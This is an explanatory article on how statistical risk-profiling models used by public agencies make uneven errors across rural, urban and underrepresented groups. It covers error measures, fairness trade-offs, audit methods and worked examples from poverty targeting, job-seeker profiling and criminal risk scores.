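# Uneven accuracy in public-sector risk profiling: how prediction errors fall on rural and underrepresented groups, and what planners can do

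## How a public agency turns records into a risk score

Risk profiling is the use of a statistical model to score people, households or places so that an agency can decide whom to help, check or pay. Governments use it when they have more candidates than they can handle and don't know the fact that would settle each case, such as a household's true income or whether someone who lost a job this week will still be out of work in a year. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) report that cash transfer programmes alone reached 1.36 billion people in 2020, and many of those programmes used a model's estimate of poverty to choose recipients.

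The estimates are wrong for some people, and errors are more common in some groups than in others. A model may predict well for city households and badly for villages. In some countries the model is less accurate for city households, and the programme misses the urban poor.

### From past cases to a decision

The same researchers simulated a cash programme in Ethiopia, and their simulation contains nearly every part of a profiling system.

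The process begins with past cases, here 4,694 households from a 2015 national survey of living standards. The model predicts from inputs, which are 54 facts about each household that an interviewer can observe or ask about in a short visit, such as whether the family owns a radio or a bicycle, what the roof and floor are made of, how many children live there and how much schooling the head of the household has. It learns from a label, the recorded outcome, which in this case is the household's total consumption over a year. Consumption is a much better measure of poverty than owning a bicycle, but it is much more expensive to collect. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) describes how reliable income data rarely exist where most people work informally, so most governments take their labels from large periodic surveys that collect inputs and true income together. In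 other fields the label comes from the agency's own files and is often a stand-in for the outcome of interest. For example, nobody can observe "risk of future maltreatment", so child welfare models predict events such as a new referral or a foster placement within two years, as Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*.

The next step is to fit the model, which in this case is a list of weights. The Ethiopian simulation used a regression that chooses weights to bring the weighted sum of the inputs close to recorded consumption across all past cases, and drops inputs that add little. The researchers fitted it on a random three-quarters of the households and tested it on the rest, because a model's error on the cases used to fit it understates its error on new ones. Frota (2026), in *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making*,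 distinguishes this kind of legible formula from machine learning, where the logic exists only as learned weights that nobody can read as a rule. Risk profiling covers both, but not a legal formula that computes a pension from a contribution record, since that involves no prediction.

To score a new household, the agency sends an interviewer with the short questionnaire and applies the weights to the answers. The result is the risk score, the model's estimate of the chance or size of the outcome for one case. In Ethiopia the model estimates consumption, so a low score means a high risk of poverty. Economists call this kind of model, which estimates poverty from a short survey of easily observed facts, a proxy means test. Where the outcome is a yes or a no, the score usually runs from 0 to 1, and analysts check its calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates. For example,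 about 20% of cases with a score of 0.2 should turn out to have the outcome.

A score decides nothing until somebody picks a cut-off, the score above which the agency selects a case. That falls to the planner, the official or body that decides what data to collect, how many people to serve and how to choose them. Usually money or staff fix the number first. Johnson County in Kansas had the resources to offer mental health outreach to 500 people in a four-month window, as Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) recount in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. Their model ranked people by the risk of a jail booking in the next year, and the 500th person's score became the cut-off. In symbols, if α is capacity, the share of the population that the programme can select, the agency selects a case with inputs *x* when

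f(x) ≥ t(α),

where f(x) is the risk score and t(α) is the value that leaves exactly a share α of the population at or above it. A larger budget lowers t(α), and people who were outside the programme are inside it although their scores have not moved.

When scores are coarse, a programme may not have enough places for everyone with the same score. Suppose it has 100 places, with 60 people in the top band and 80 in the next. The top band takes 60 places, which leaves 40 for the 80 people in the second. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, model selection within this "cutoff category" as a lottery, which here gives each person a one-in-two chance, while people in lower bands have none. Other programmes fix the cut-off itself, for example at the poverty line, and let the number of recipients vary. Grosh, Leite and colleagues (2022) compared the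 two approaches in *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, a World Bank book, and found that they lead to different outcomes even with the same models.

The last part is the action, such as a bank transfer, a call from a caseworker, or a letter that opens an audit. Some agencies do an individual check first, which means finding out a person's true status by visit, interview or examination.

### Counting the errors

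Suppose a programme has places for 100 of 1,000 households, so its capacity is 10%. If 100 of the households are truly poor, the base rate, the share of a group that truly has the outcome, is also 10%. The agency ranks all 1,000 households by score and pays the top 100. A careful survey afterwards shows that 60 of the households it paid were poor.

The other 40 paid households are inclusion errors, or false positives, which are cases the agency selected but should not have. Another 40 households were poor and got nothing. They are exclusion errors, or false negatives, which are cases the agency should have selected but did not. Recall is the number of correctly selected cases divided by the number that should have been selected, here 60 of 100. Precision is the number of correctly selected cases divided by the number selected, also 60 of 100.

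Overall accuracy, the share of all 1,000 households that the agency classified correctly, is a much poorer guide. It is 92% in this example, but an agency that paid nobody would score 90%. Moon, Saxena and their co-authors found the same problem with records from a child welfare agency in the US Midwest. One of their models, fitted on 145 families, was right 86.4% of the time but identified only 16.7% of the cases in which the child did not return to the birth parents.

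Recall and precision are equal above because the number of places, K, equals the number of households in need, N. If the agency finds H of the needy households, recall is H/N and precision is H/K. When K equals N, each place that goes to a household not in need leaves one needy household without a place, so the errors come in pairs. When K and N differ, exclusion errors exceed inclusion errors by exactly N − K, however good the model is.

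The table takes the same 100 selected households and changes only the definition of need.

| Who counts as in need | Number in need | Found | Exclusion errors | Inclusion errors | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 60 | 80% | 40% |
| Poorest 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60% | 60% |
| Poorest 200 | 200 | 75 | 125 | 25 | 37.5% | 75% |

If 200 households are in need and the programme has 100 places, even a flawless model has a recall of 50%. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* gives a similar example with ten people, four of whom are poor. The programme pays exactly the poorest two, so its exclusion error is 50% measured against the poverty line and zero measured against the poorest fifth. The book therefore advises that some exclusion is inevitable when budgets are rationed, and that the way to reduce it without more money is to reduce inclusion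 errors.

Error rates depend on how many places a programme has, as well as on how well the model ranks households. *AllotNet* (2026) tests a model that ranks households for humanitarian aid. In a 2016 data set from Kismayo in Somalia, 15% of households were selected. Measured against households with very poor diets, the exclusion error was 74.6% and the inclusion error 5.8%. There was only about one place for every four such households, so even perfect ranking would have missed nearly three-quarters of them. When the number of places matched the number in need, both errors were 18.2%. A 2019 data set from Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh had the opposite imbalance, with nearly five places for each household in serious food insecurity, and the inclusion error was 88.2%. Both errors were still 75.2% when the numbers matched, so the ranking itself was weak there.

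Published error rates can have different denominators. *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (2025) sets out the usual formulas in poverty work, which divide exclusion errors by all the poor and inclusion errors by all the selected. These rates equal one minus recall and one minus precision. The standard statistical "false positive rate" instead divides inclusion errors by everyone who is not in need. In the example of 1,000 households, the false positive rate is 40 out of 900, or 4.4%, while the inclusion error is 40%.

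A lottery is the natural baseline for a targeting model, since the share of its picks who are poor should match the share of poor households in the population. Follett and Henderson (2022), in *A Hybrid Approach to Targeting Social Assistance*, set the number of places equal to the number of poor households, which makes the inclusion and exclusion error rates equal. In their data, a lottery would have been wrong for 80% of its picks in Burkina Faso and 70% in Indonesia, compared with 57% and 30% for the proxy means test at its best. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) cites averages across nine African countries of about 37% for inclusion error and 72% for exclusion error. The gap suggests that the models selected fewer than half as many households as were poor, so part of the 72% comes from selecting so few households rather than from ranking them badly.

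### Offering something and threatening something

When profiling leads to cash, training or care, exclusion is the error to watch, because a household that receives a grant by mistake loses nothing, while a person the agency misses goes without help. If profiling leads instead to a fraud check or a child protection inquiry, the harm falls on people the agency selected wrongly. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) built this distinction into *Aequitas*, a free toolkit for auditing models group by group. They advise users to concentrate on false negatives when the intervention is assistive, and on false positives when it could hurt people or is very expensive.

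It can be hard to classify an intervention as punitive or assistive. *Aequitas* gives housing inspections as an example of a punitive intervention, since the owner may face fines and repair bills. Rodolfa and Ghani, who both worked on the toolkit, later treated housing inspections in San José, California, as assistance because they were meant to protect tenants. Both descriptions are correct, since the same inspection can penalize the owner and help the tenants. Child protection is even harder to classify. A needless inquiry can do lasting damage to a family, but a missed case can leave a child in danger, so an agency would be negligent if it tracked only its inclusion errors.

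Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, suggests the more practical test of asking who bears the consequences when the system selects someone wrongly. Los Angeles County predicts who is likely to become homeless and offers them help, so a mistaken selection costs the county some money. Michigan's MiDAS system, which checked unemployment benefit claims, automatically accused roughly 40,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2015, and the accused bore the consequences until litigation ended in a $20 million settlement in 2024. The test is useful without Dedyaev's broader claim that systems tend to shift from support towards control, which is best taken as a hypothesis because he covered only six American cases and coded them alone.

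The main uses today fall on both sides:

- Proxy means tests help to select recipients of cash and other aid in at least fifty low- and middle-income countries.
- Job-seeker profiling predicts long-term unemployment so that offices can direct support early, though German offices still leave that judgement to caseworkers.
- Health payment scores predict the cost of a patient's care from age, sex and diagnoses, and public insurers such as Medicare in the United States use them to set what a health plan receives, so the score fixes an amount and needs no cut-off.
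- Benefit and tax checks use scores to pick claims or returns for scrutiny; the US Internal Revenue Service selects taxpayers for audit in this way, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- Child welfare models help staff decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate.

### Who counts as rural, and who is underrepresented

"Rural" has no single official meaning, even within one government. Since the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau has classified densely settled areas with at least 5,000 people or 2,000 housing units as urban and everywhere else as rural. The Office of Management and Budget classifies whole counties as metropolitan or non-metropolitan by the size of their urban core and by commuting, and many researchers use "non-metropolitan" to mean rural. A ranch at the far edge of a large metropolitan county is therefore rural under the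 first definition and metropolitan under the second. India's census classifies a place as urban if it has at least 5,000 people, a density of at least 400 per square kilometre and at least three-quarters of its working men outside farming, so a farming town of 6,000 is a village there but could well be urban in the United States.

Moving the boundary between urban and rural areas shifts households from one group to the other, so the measured gap in accuracy can grow or vanish even though the model's predictions stay the same.

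A group is underrepresented when it makes up a smaller share of the past cases than of the population that the agency scores, for example 15% of the survey but 40% of the country. Majorities and minorities can both be underrepresented, and a small group can have a proportionate share of the records and still supply too few for a model to learn much from. Rural households are not always underrepresented, since survey designers can deliberately interview more of them. Even when a group is well represented in the survey, some of its households may be missing when the agency scores people, because no interviewer has entered them in the registry.

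The rural–urban divide is only one of several that matter to planners. When El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find pupils at risk of dropping out, it was concerned about gender, age relative to grade and the urban–rural divide. In the first analyses by Rodolfa and colleagues, the large disparities involved pupils well above the usual age for their grade.

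## Measuring accuracy group by group

An auditor can test whether a model works as well in villages as in cities by taking past cases not used to fit it, splitting them by group and computing the same measures for each group. This requires the true outcome for every case, including people the agency did not select, but many agencies know the outcome only for people they checked. Five measures cover most of what a planner needs.

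| Measure | What the auditor computes in each group | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking quality | The chance that a random case with the outcome scores higher than a random case without it, known as the AUC | Can the model tell people in this group apart? |
| Recall | Correctly selected cases divided by all true cases | How much of the group's need does the programme reach? |
| False positive rate | Wrongly selected cases divided by everyone without the outcome | How likely is selection for someone who should be left alone? |
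| Calibration | The observed rate of the outcome among cases with similar scores | Does a score of 0.2 mean the same in both groups? |
| Average signed error | The mean of predicted minus true values | Does the model make this group look richer or poorer than it is? |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. When the outcome is a quantity such as consumption, auditors often use a rank correlation instead, which is 1 when the model's ranking matches the true ranking and about 0 when the two are unrelated.

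### Good national ranking, poor local ranking

The table shows ten invented places, from poorest to richest. The first five are villages and the other five are city neighbourhoods.

| | Village | Village | Village | Village | Village | City | City | City | City | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Model's rank | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 7 |

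The usual rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a place's two ranks and n is the number of places. Over all ten places, the squared differences add up to 40 and the correlation is a respectable 0.76. Within the five villages, they add up to 20 and the correlation is zero, and the same is true of the five city neighbourhoods. The model has learned only that villages are poorer than city neighbourhoods. A programme with money for five places would choose the five poorest, but a programme for the two poorest villages would find only one of them, slightly more than a random draw among the villages would find on average.

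Poverty maps made from satellite images have the same weakness. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (2023) reports that they separate rich from poor less well within urban and rural areas than across a whole country. Errors can also be larger in particular places even when national accuracy is high. In *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026) used mobile phone records and satellite data to predict an index of household assets for 13,985 divisions in Sri Lanka, the country's smallest administrative units. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.853 with the census index nationally, but errors were 10.8% higher in divisions unlike their neighbours, such as a poor division surrounded by richer ones.

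The choice of test cases also affects measured accuracy. When Algama and colleagues set aside test divisions at random, recall was 4.1 percentage points higher than when they set aside whole districts. Neighbouring divisions resemble each other, so a random split tests the model on divisions similar to those it was trained on. The lower figure is the relevant one for an agency that wants to score unsurveyed districts.

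When an auditor compares predicted ranks with true ranks, the average signed error for a whole country is always zero, however bad the model is, because both rankings have the same average. The measure is informative only when the auditor calculates it separately for each group. In countries where poverty is mostly rural, according to *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, the maps rank urban areas as poorer, relative to rural ones, than they really are. A programme that pays the poorest places would then send cities some money that should go to rural areas.

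### Why the measures conflict

When groups have different base rates, it is usually mathematically impossible for a model to do equally well on every measure in every group.

Take a group of n people with base rate p. The number truly in need is pn. If the model misses a share FNR of them (the false negative rate, or one minus recall), it selects pn(1 − FNR) of them correctly. Every correct selection comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, where PPV, the positive predictive value, is the statisticians' name for precision. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong selections, and dividing that by the (1 − p)n people not in need gives the false positive rate:

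FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a model has a precision of 0.5 and a miss rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 100 people are in need. The programme finds 60 of them and mistakenly selects 60 of the 900 who are not in need, a false positive rate of 6.7%. In the second group, 200 people are in need. The programme finds 120 of them and mistakenly selects 120 of the 800 who are not, a false positive rate of 15%. A person who is not in need is therefore more than twice as likely to be selected in the second group, even though precision and the miss rate are the same in both.

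Lowering the second group's false positive rate to 6.7% means allowing only 53 false positives. If precision stays at 50%, the programme can then make only 53 correct selections in that group, and recall drops from 60% to 27%. If recall stays at 60%, precision rises to 69%, and selection becomes stronger evidence of need in that group than in the first. The two groups can have the same false positive rate, precision and recall only if their base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

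Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used the formula to explain a public dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Using data from Broward County, Florida, journalists at ProPublica had shown that 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend were labelled high-risk, compared with 23% of White defendants who did not. The miss rates were 28% for Black defendants and 48% for White defendants, and the recorded reoffending rates were 51% and 39%. These rates imply a precision of about 62% for Black defendants and 59% for White defendants, so the score's defenders could cite its nearly equal precision while its critics cited the large gap in false positive rates.

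A calibrated score doesn't always have equal precision in both groups, because the people above the cut-off in one group can have a different mix of moderate and very high scores from those in the other. The first version of Chouldechova's paper claimed that it must, but the revised version, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), states its result for equal precision. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan separately proved a similar conflict for calibrated scores.

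Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that unequal error rates reflect how risk is spread within each group more than the quality of the decisions. They estimated the risk of violent reoffending from the Broward County records and got an AUC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for White defendants, although the false positive rates were far apart. They then deliberately worsened the scores of Black defendants by grouping low-risk and high-risk people together and giving them all the average. The false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had dropped to 0.57, a loss of accuracy that a planner looking only at false positive rates would have counted as an improvement.

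Calibration can mislead in the same way. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores loan applicants only by postcode. If Black and White applicants in the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but they exclude every creditworthy person in a poor area. The rural equivalent is a model that gives every household in a village the village's average poverty rate. It would pass a calibration test but be useless for choosing between neighbours, so auditors should check calibration and ranking quality together.

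Recall is worth reporting for each group even when base rates explain part of the gap, because a poor family outside the programme goes without money whatever the statistical reason. With a calibrated score and one national cut-off, the group with the higher base rate will usually have higher recall and more false positives. Where poverty is mostly rural, such a cut-off tends to leave out the urban poor.

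### How sure can an auditor be?

An auditor can measure recall only on true cases, and a rural test sample may contain few of them. If the model finds a share r of m true cases, the approximate 95% confidence interval is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/m).

If the model finds 60% of the poor rural households in a sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from 58% to 62% when the sample has 2,000 such households, and from 45% to 75% when it has 40. If a tenth of rural households are poor, finding 40 poor ones takes about 400 rural interviews. The test set in the Ethiopian simulation had only about 1,170 households for the whole country.

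The comparison between groups is just as uncertain. If recall is 70% among 2,000 poor urban households and 60% among 40 poor rural ones, the gap is 10 points, with an interval from about 5 points in favour of rural households to 25 points against them. That range includes both equal recall and a very serious gap, so a finding of "no significant difference" in such an audit is not reassuring. The auditor would need about 370 poor rural households to reduce the margin of error on rural recall to 5 points either way.

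Survey estimates are often less precise than this formula implies, because interviewers visit several households in each village and neighbours tend to resemble each other. Statisticians adjust by multiplying the variance by 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of cases per village and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same village. With ten poor households per village and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 40 households give about as much information as 21 independent ones. The interval widens to roughly 39–81%.

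The measured gap between rural and urban accuracy depends on where "rural" begins, which collecting more cases does not settle. Take a hypothetical country with 1,000 poor households in big cities, 400 in small towns and 600 in remote villages, where the model finds 70%, 30% and 60% of them respectively. If the towns count as rural, recall is 48% in rural areas and 70% in urban areas, a gap of 22 points. If they count as urban, rural recall is 60% and urban recall is 59%. The second boundary hides the low recall in the towns by averaging them with the cities.

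A model's measured accuracy in rural and urban areas can change with how the areas are divided, which geographers have long known as the modifiable areal unit problem. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) note in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* that researchers have shown a developer can exploit this by choosing a division that makes a model look fair. An auditor can guard against such choices by fixing the definition of "rural" before seeing the results, repeating the analysis under at least one other definition, and reporting in-between places such as small towns separately.

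### German job seekers

Kern, Bach and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, tested how much accuracy for different groups depends on choices made while building the model. They used the official employment histories of 303,724 people in Germany, who had 643,690 spells of unemployment between 2010 and 2016. About 15% of the spells lasted more than a year, the official definition of long-term unemployment. The models predicted this outcome from 157 inputs, such as past wages, time in earlier jobs and schooling.

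The researchers compared four kinds of model: logistic regression, a penalized version that shrinks unhelpful weights, random forests, which average many decision trees, and gradient boosting, which adds small trees in sequence to correct earlier errors. They then used the scores to select spells for support under three rules. The first chose the 10% of spells with the highest risk, and the second chose the top 25%. The third chose the middle 50%, following an Austrian plan to concentrate help on people with middling prospects.

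*When Small Decisions Have Big Impact* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2024) extended the group's first study with a second test year and models that used gender and nationality as inputs. That made 16 models and, with three selection rules, 48 sets of decisions for each test year. The models' AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.77, similar to that of systems in other countries. For 2016, the best model in the first study had a precision of 37% and a recall of 29% when it selected the top tenth. Selecting the top quarter raised recall to 58% and lowered precision to 30%.

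In both test years, the models were about as accurate for women as for job seekers overall, less accurate for people without German nationality, and least accurate for non-German men. Who would get support depended heavily on the selection rule and the type of model, as the 2021 figures show. Each figure is the share of non-German spells selected minus the share of German spells selected, in percentage points.

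| Selection rule, 2016 | Ordinary logistic regression | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Highest 10% of risk | −7 | −6 |
| Highest 25% of risk | +1 | −12 |
| Middle 50% of risk | +20 | +23 |

Long-term unemployment was actually 2 percentage points less common among non-German spells. Part of the widening of this gap comes from scale, because selecting 25% of spells means selecting about twice as many as became long-term. The miss rates are clearer evidence. Under both high-risk rules, the models in the 2024 study missed long-term unemployment more often among non-Germans than among Germans, while under the middle-risk rule they missed it more often among Germans.

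Logistic regression looks the fairest in the middle row, but Kern and colleagues found that it also lost the most accuracy for subgroups, especially under that row's rule, so an auditor who checked only who was selected would have picked the wrong model. Other choices mattered less. Leaving out gender and nationality barely changed overall performance, and the 2021 study found similar disparities whether the models were trained on six years of records or only the latest year.

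Errors can go in the opposite direction elsewhere. In Flanders, Desiere and Struyven found that the employment service's model wrongly labelled migrants, disabled people and older job seekers as high-risk more often than others. It therefore over-selected migrants, whereas the German models under-selected them. Neither German study compared regions, so they do not show whether rural job seekers would fare worse. The researchers also could not compare the models with the caseworkers who make these judgements in Germany today.

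### An audit for people in places

Geography also makes unfairness harder to identify. For example, a local factory closure may cause benefit refusals to cluster in districts where a minority happens to live. Jafta and colleagues propose a six-step protocol for distinguishing such coincidences from unfairness. More laws now require audits, but they give little guidance on how to judge the results.

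1. The regulator, with experts and the people affected, declares which facts make two people comparable. The auditor later removes the part of each fact that location explains, so that living in a richer area does not count as merit.
2. The regulator declares, before anyone looks at the outcomes, how much regional variation a fair system could show. If it allows none, every local difference looks like discrimination. If it allows any pattern at all, real discrimination disappears into the pattern.
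3. The auditor maps where the protected group lives and how the relevant facts vary by place, without using the outcomes.
4. The auditor pairs comparable people from different areas and measures how often the one in the area with more protected-group residents got the worse outcome. Closer matches and larger differences between areas count for more. Repeating this over many plausible versions of the maps gives a range of values in place of a single score, and the auditor takes a value near the bottom of that range as the test figure.
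5. The auditor simulates outcomes for the same people under the declared fair system, 499 times in the trials, and checks whether the real figure is unusually high by comparison.
6. The auditor reports the verdict together with the declarations, the uncertainty and the simulated benchmark.

The fifth step is the reason a threshold from one city cannot be used in another. Even under a fair system, the person from the minority area will do worse in some pairs by chance. The normal number of such pairs differs from city to city because it depends on where people live and on how local conditions happen to coincide with the minority's neighbourhoods.

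Jafta and colleagues tested this on simulated cities of 800 residents, where they knew which systems were fair. They set a threshold that only 5% of fair cities without local clustering would exceed, and then applied it to fair cities with clustering. It wrongly flagged 21% of them when the audit had the true maps, and 9.2% when it had to estimate them. Calibrating each audit on its own city cut these rates to 6.2% and 3.4%. A bigger sample did not rescue the borrowed threshold, which still flagged 17.8% of fair cities with 1,600 residents. Two of their cities show how it can fail in both directions:

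| | City A, fair | City B, unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Test figure | 0.0468 | 0.0405 |
| Borrowed threshold | 0.0441 | 0.0441 |
| City's own threshold | 0.0508 | 0.0396 |
| Verdict by the borrowed threshold | Unfair | Fair |
| Verdict by the city's own threshold | Fair | Unfair |

Simpler limits have the same weakness. Suppose a regulator allows false positive rates to differ between groups by at most 5 percentage points. A model with the precision and miss rate from the earlier example would fail where the base rates are 10% and 20% (a false positive rate gap of 8.3 points) and pass where they are 10% and 12% (a gap of 1.5 points).

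With estimated maps, the protocol caught only 22.4% of the unfair cities, compared with 27.4% for the borrowed threshold, so a clean result is weak evidence that a system is fair. The second step also strongly affects the verdict. In trials with the true maps, the audit caught 46.6% of unfair cities with a moderately smooth regional pattern but only 14.6% with a more detailed one. No data can determine which pattern to use, so the regulator has to choose one first.

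For rural residents, the protocol is useful mainly for its procedure. It measures disadvantage that follows where a protected group lives, so a village that does badly for other reasons does not affect the result. It also compares the decisions people receive rather than the accuracy of the predictions behind them. A planner worried about rural accuracy can still follow the same order of work by defining "rural" and the acceptable reasons for a gap in advance, then simulating how large a gap a sound model would show with the country's base rates and sample sizes.

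## How lower accuracy turns into unequal treatment

A programme can select one group several times as often as another, even when both are equally needy and face the same cut-off, if its model predicts need better in the first group. When the inputs contain little information about a household's need, the model's best estimate is close to the average for similar households, so nearly every household in a poorly predicted group gets a middling score. A programme with few places takes only households with very high scores, and hardly any in that group have one.

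### A worked example

Suppose equal numbers of people live in cities and villages, and need follows the same bell curve in both places, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is the model's estimate of a person's need on that scale. Its correlation with true need is 0.8 in cities and 0.4 in villages, and the programme has places for 10% of the population.

The share of the variation in need that such a score captures is the square of the correlation, which is 0.64 in cities and 0.16 in villages. Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, derives the score that a person with true need *a* can expect in a group whose average need is μ:

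expected score = (1 − γ)μ + γa,

where γ is the captured share. Take someone with a need of 1.5, which puts them among the neediest 7% of people. In a city, that person can expect a score of 0.96. An equally needy villager can expect 0.24.

The scores themselves have a standard deviation of 0.8 in cities and 0.4 in villages, so the common cut-off t has to satisfy

½[1 − Φ(t/0.8)] + ½[1 − Φ(t/0.4)] = 0.10,

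where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The solution is about 0.76. The programme then selects 17% of city residents and 3% of villagers, although need is identical in the two places. The city resident with a need of 1.5 has a 66% chance of a place, and the villager has an 8% chance. A villager would need to be 4.75 standard deviations above average to expect a score at the cut-off, and practically nobody is.

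Recall is just as uneven, with the programme reaching about 74% of the neediest tenth in cities and 10% of the neediest tenth in villages. If the model predicted need as well in villages as in cities, the programme would reach 56% in both. City residents therefore gain from the model's lower accuracy in villages, including some who are not among the neediest. Of the city residents selected, 44% belong to the neediest tenth, compared with 56% if accuracy were equal.

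As with the bank that scores applicants by postcode, a calibration test would not catch this, because the scores are right on average in both groups. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (Garg, Kim and Reingold, 2019) describes the extreme case. Half the people in each of two groups qualify for a loan. The model correctly scores everyone in one group as 0 or 1 and gives everyone in the other 0.5. Both sets of scores are calibrated, but a cut-off of 0.7 selects every qualified person in the first group and nobody in the second.

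Scores can cluster because a group's outcomes are inherently harder to predict, or because the agency lost information about the group, for example through patchy records or a model tuned to the majority. Garg and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to tell which is the cause. The difference matters to planners because only lost information can be recovered.

### When the gap reverses

Weak prediction does not always cost a group places. The table keeps the same two populations and changes only the capacity.

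| Capacity | Cut-off | City residents selected | Villagers selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 17% | 3% |
| 30% | 0.28 | 36% | 24% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | −0.28 | 64% | 76% |
| 90% | −0.76 | 83% | 97% |

When a programme can serve more than half of the people it scores, the cut-off lies below the average score. Villagers' scores cluster near the average, so most stay above the cut-off. A programme that excludes only the best-off tenth would exclude 17% of city residents and 3% of villagers.

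Capacity matters here only because it moves the cut-off past the average, and a group's own level of need can do the same. If a group has average need μ, its scores correlate with need at r, and the cut-off is t, the programme selects a share Φ((μ − t)/r) of the group. As r shrinks, that share approaches zero if the group's average is below the cut-off and 100% if it is above. Suppose the cut-off is the poverty line and the average villager is 0.4 standard deviations needier than the line, so that about 66% of villagers are poor. The programme would select 69% of them with a correlation of 0.8 and 84% with a correlation of 0.4. If the average villager were instead 0.4 standard deviations better off than the line, 34% would be poor, and the programme would select 31% and 16%. A programme with weak predictions can therefore select nearly everyone in a poor village, including better-off households,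 and miss most of the poor in a village that is doing slightly better.

Selecting the middle of the range also favours the poorly predicted group. A rule that took the middle half of all scores in the example would select 64% of villagers and 36% of city residents. Clustering may partly explain why the middle-risk rule in the German job-seeker study selected so many non-Germans, but Kern and colleagues did not test this.

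The formula above assumes that scores shrink towards the group's own average, which happens when the inputs include location or enough facts that vary with location. Otherwise, scores shrink towards an average shared by everyone. Suppose the average need is 1 in villages and 0.5 nationally, and the model captures 16% of the variation. A villager with a need of 2 can expect a score of 1.16 if scores shrink towards the village average and 0.74 if they shrink towards the national one. In the national case, the average villager's score is 0.58 instead of 1, so the model understates need in villages, and an audit of average signed error would reveal this. Where villages are better off than cities, the same error overstates villagers' need, which works in their favour.

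Corbett-Davies and Goel found this kind of error in COMPAS, which does not take gender into account. In Broward County, fewer than half of the women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men with that score. These women reoffended at about the same rate as men who scored five.

A third kind of score, such as an exam mark or a single week's spending diary, does not shrink. It is a raw measurement, equal to the truth plus noise, and noise spreads scores out. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) proves that if two groups have the same true distribution and a common cut-off, a programme with room for fewer than half of the people over-selects the group with the noisier measurements. Using raw measurements with correlations of 0.8 and 0.4 in the worked example exactly reverses the result, so that the programme selects 3% of city residents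 and 17% of villagers. A planner can tell which situation applies by comparing the spread of scores in the two groups before choosing a cut-off.

### Fraud checks and detention

If the score triggers a fraud check instead of a grant, the same arithmetic means that the poorly predicted group faces fewer wrongful checks. If the scale in the worked example measured the risk of a false claim and the agency checked the top 10% of scores, it would wrongly check about 11% of city residents outside the riskiest tenth, but only 2% of villagers outside it. It would also catch 74% of the riskiest city residents but only 10% of the riskiest villagers. Honest city residents would therefore bear most of the burden of checks, while most rural fraud would go unnoticed.

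Two groups can have different false positive rates just because risk varies more within one of them. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) simulates two populations with the same average risk and a single cut-off for detention. The population with more high-risk people has higher detention and false positive rates. When Corbett-Davies and Goel made the risk scores for Black defendants less accurate, that group's false positive rate fell. A low false positive rate among rural claimants may therefore mean only that the model ranks them badly.

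The protection disappears if the group's average risk is above the cut-off. Weak prediction then leads inspectors to visit almost every household, including the honest ones, because nothing in the records sets them apart.

### Equal accuracy, different averages

A model that is equally accurate for two groups can still have different recall for each if their averages differ. Reich studied this in lending, where applicants with high scores are approved. In one of Reich's examples, ability to repay averages 0 in one group and −1 in the other, the score captures half the variation in both, and anyone with ability above 0 would repay. These values imply that a strict lender with a cut-off of 1 approves 29% of creditworthy people in the higher group and 9% in the lower one. A lenient lender with a cut-off of −1 approves 97% and 88%.

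Two people with the same ability but from groups with different averages get different expected scores, because the formula moves each score towards the group's average. In a poverty programme, a high score means greater need, so the group with the lower average is better off. This is one reason a single cut-off tends to miss the urban poor where poverty is mostly rural. If the model is less accurate in villages, the effects of lower accuracy and of different group averages can work in opposite directions, and planners can only tell which is larger by calculating both with the country's own figures.

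Reich also proved that the lower-average group can have recall at least as high as the other group's only if it makes up a larger share of those selected than of those who truly qualify, or if both its selections and its rejections are more accurate than the other group's. This follows because a group's recall equals its precision multiplied by the share of the group selected, divided by its base rate.

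The empirical test used households' answers to a US Census Bureau panel survey to predict whether they would report paying their rent, mortgage and utilities two years later. About 93% of people with more than a high school education did, compared with 89% of the rest. The basic model used only total assets, total debt and monthly income, not education, but at every cut-off it approved a smaller share of creditworthy people in the less-educated group than in the more-educated group.

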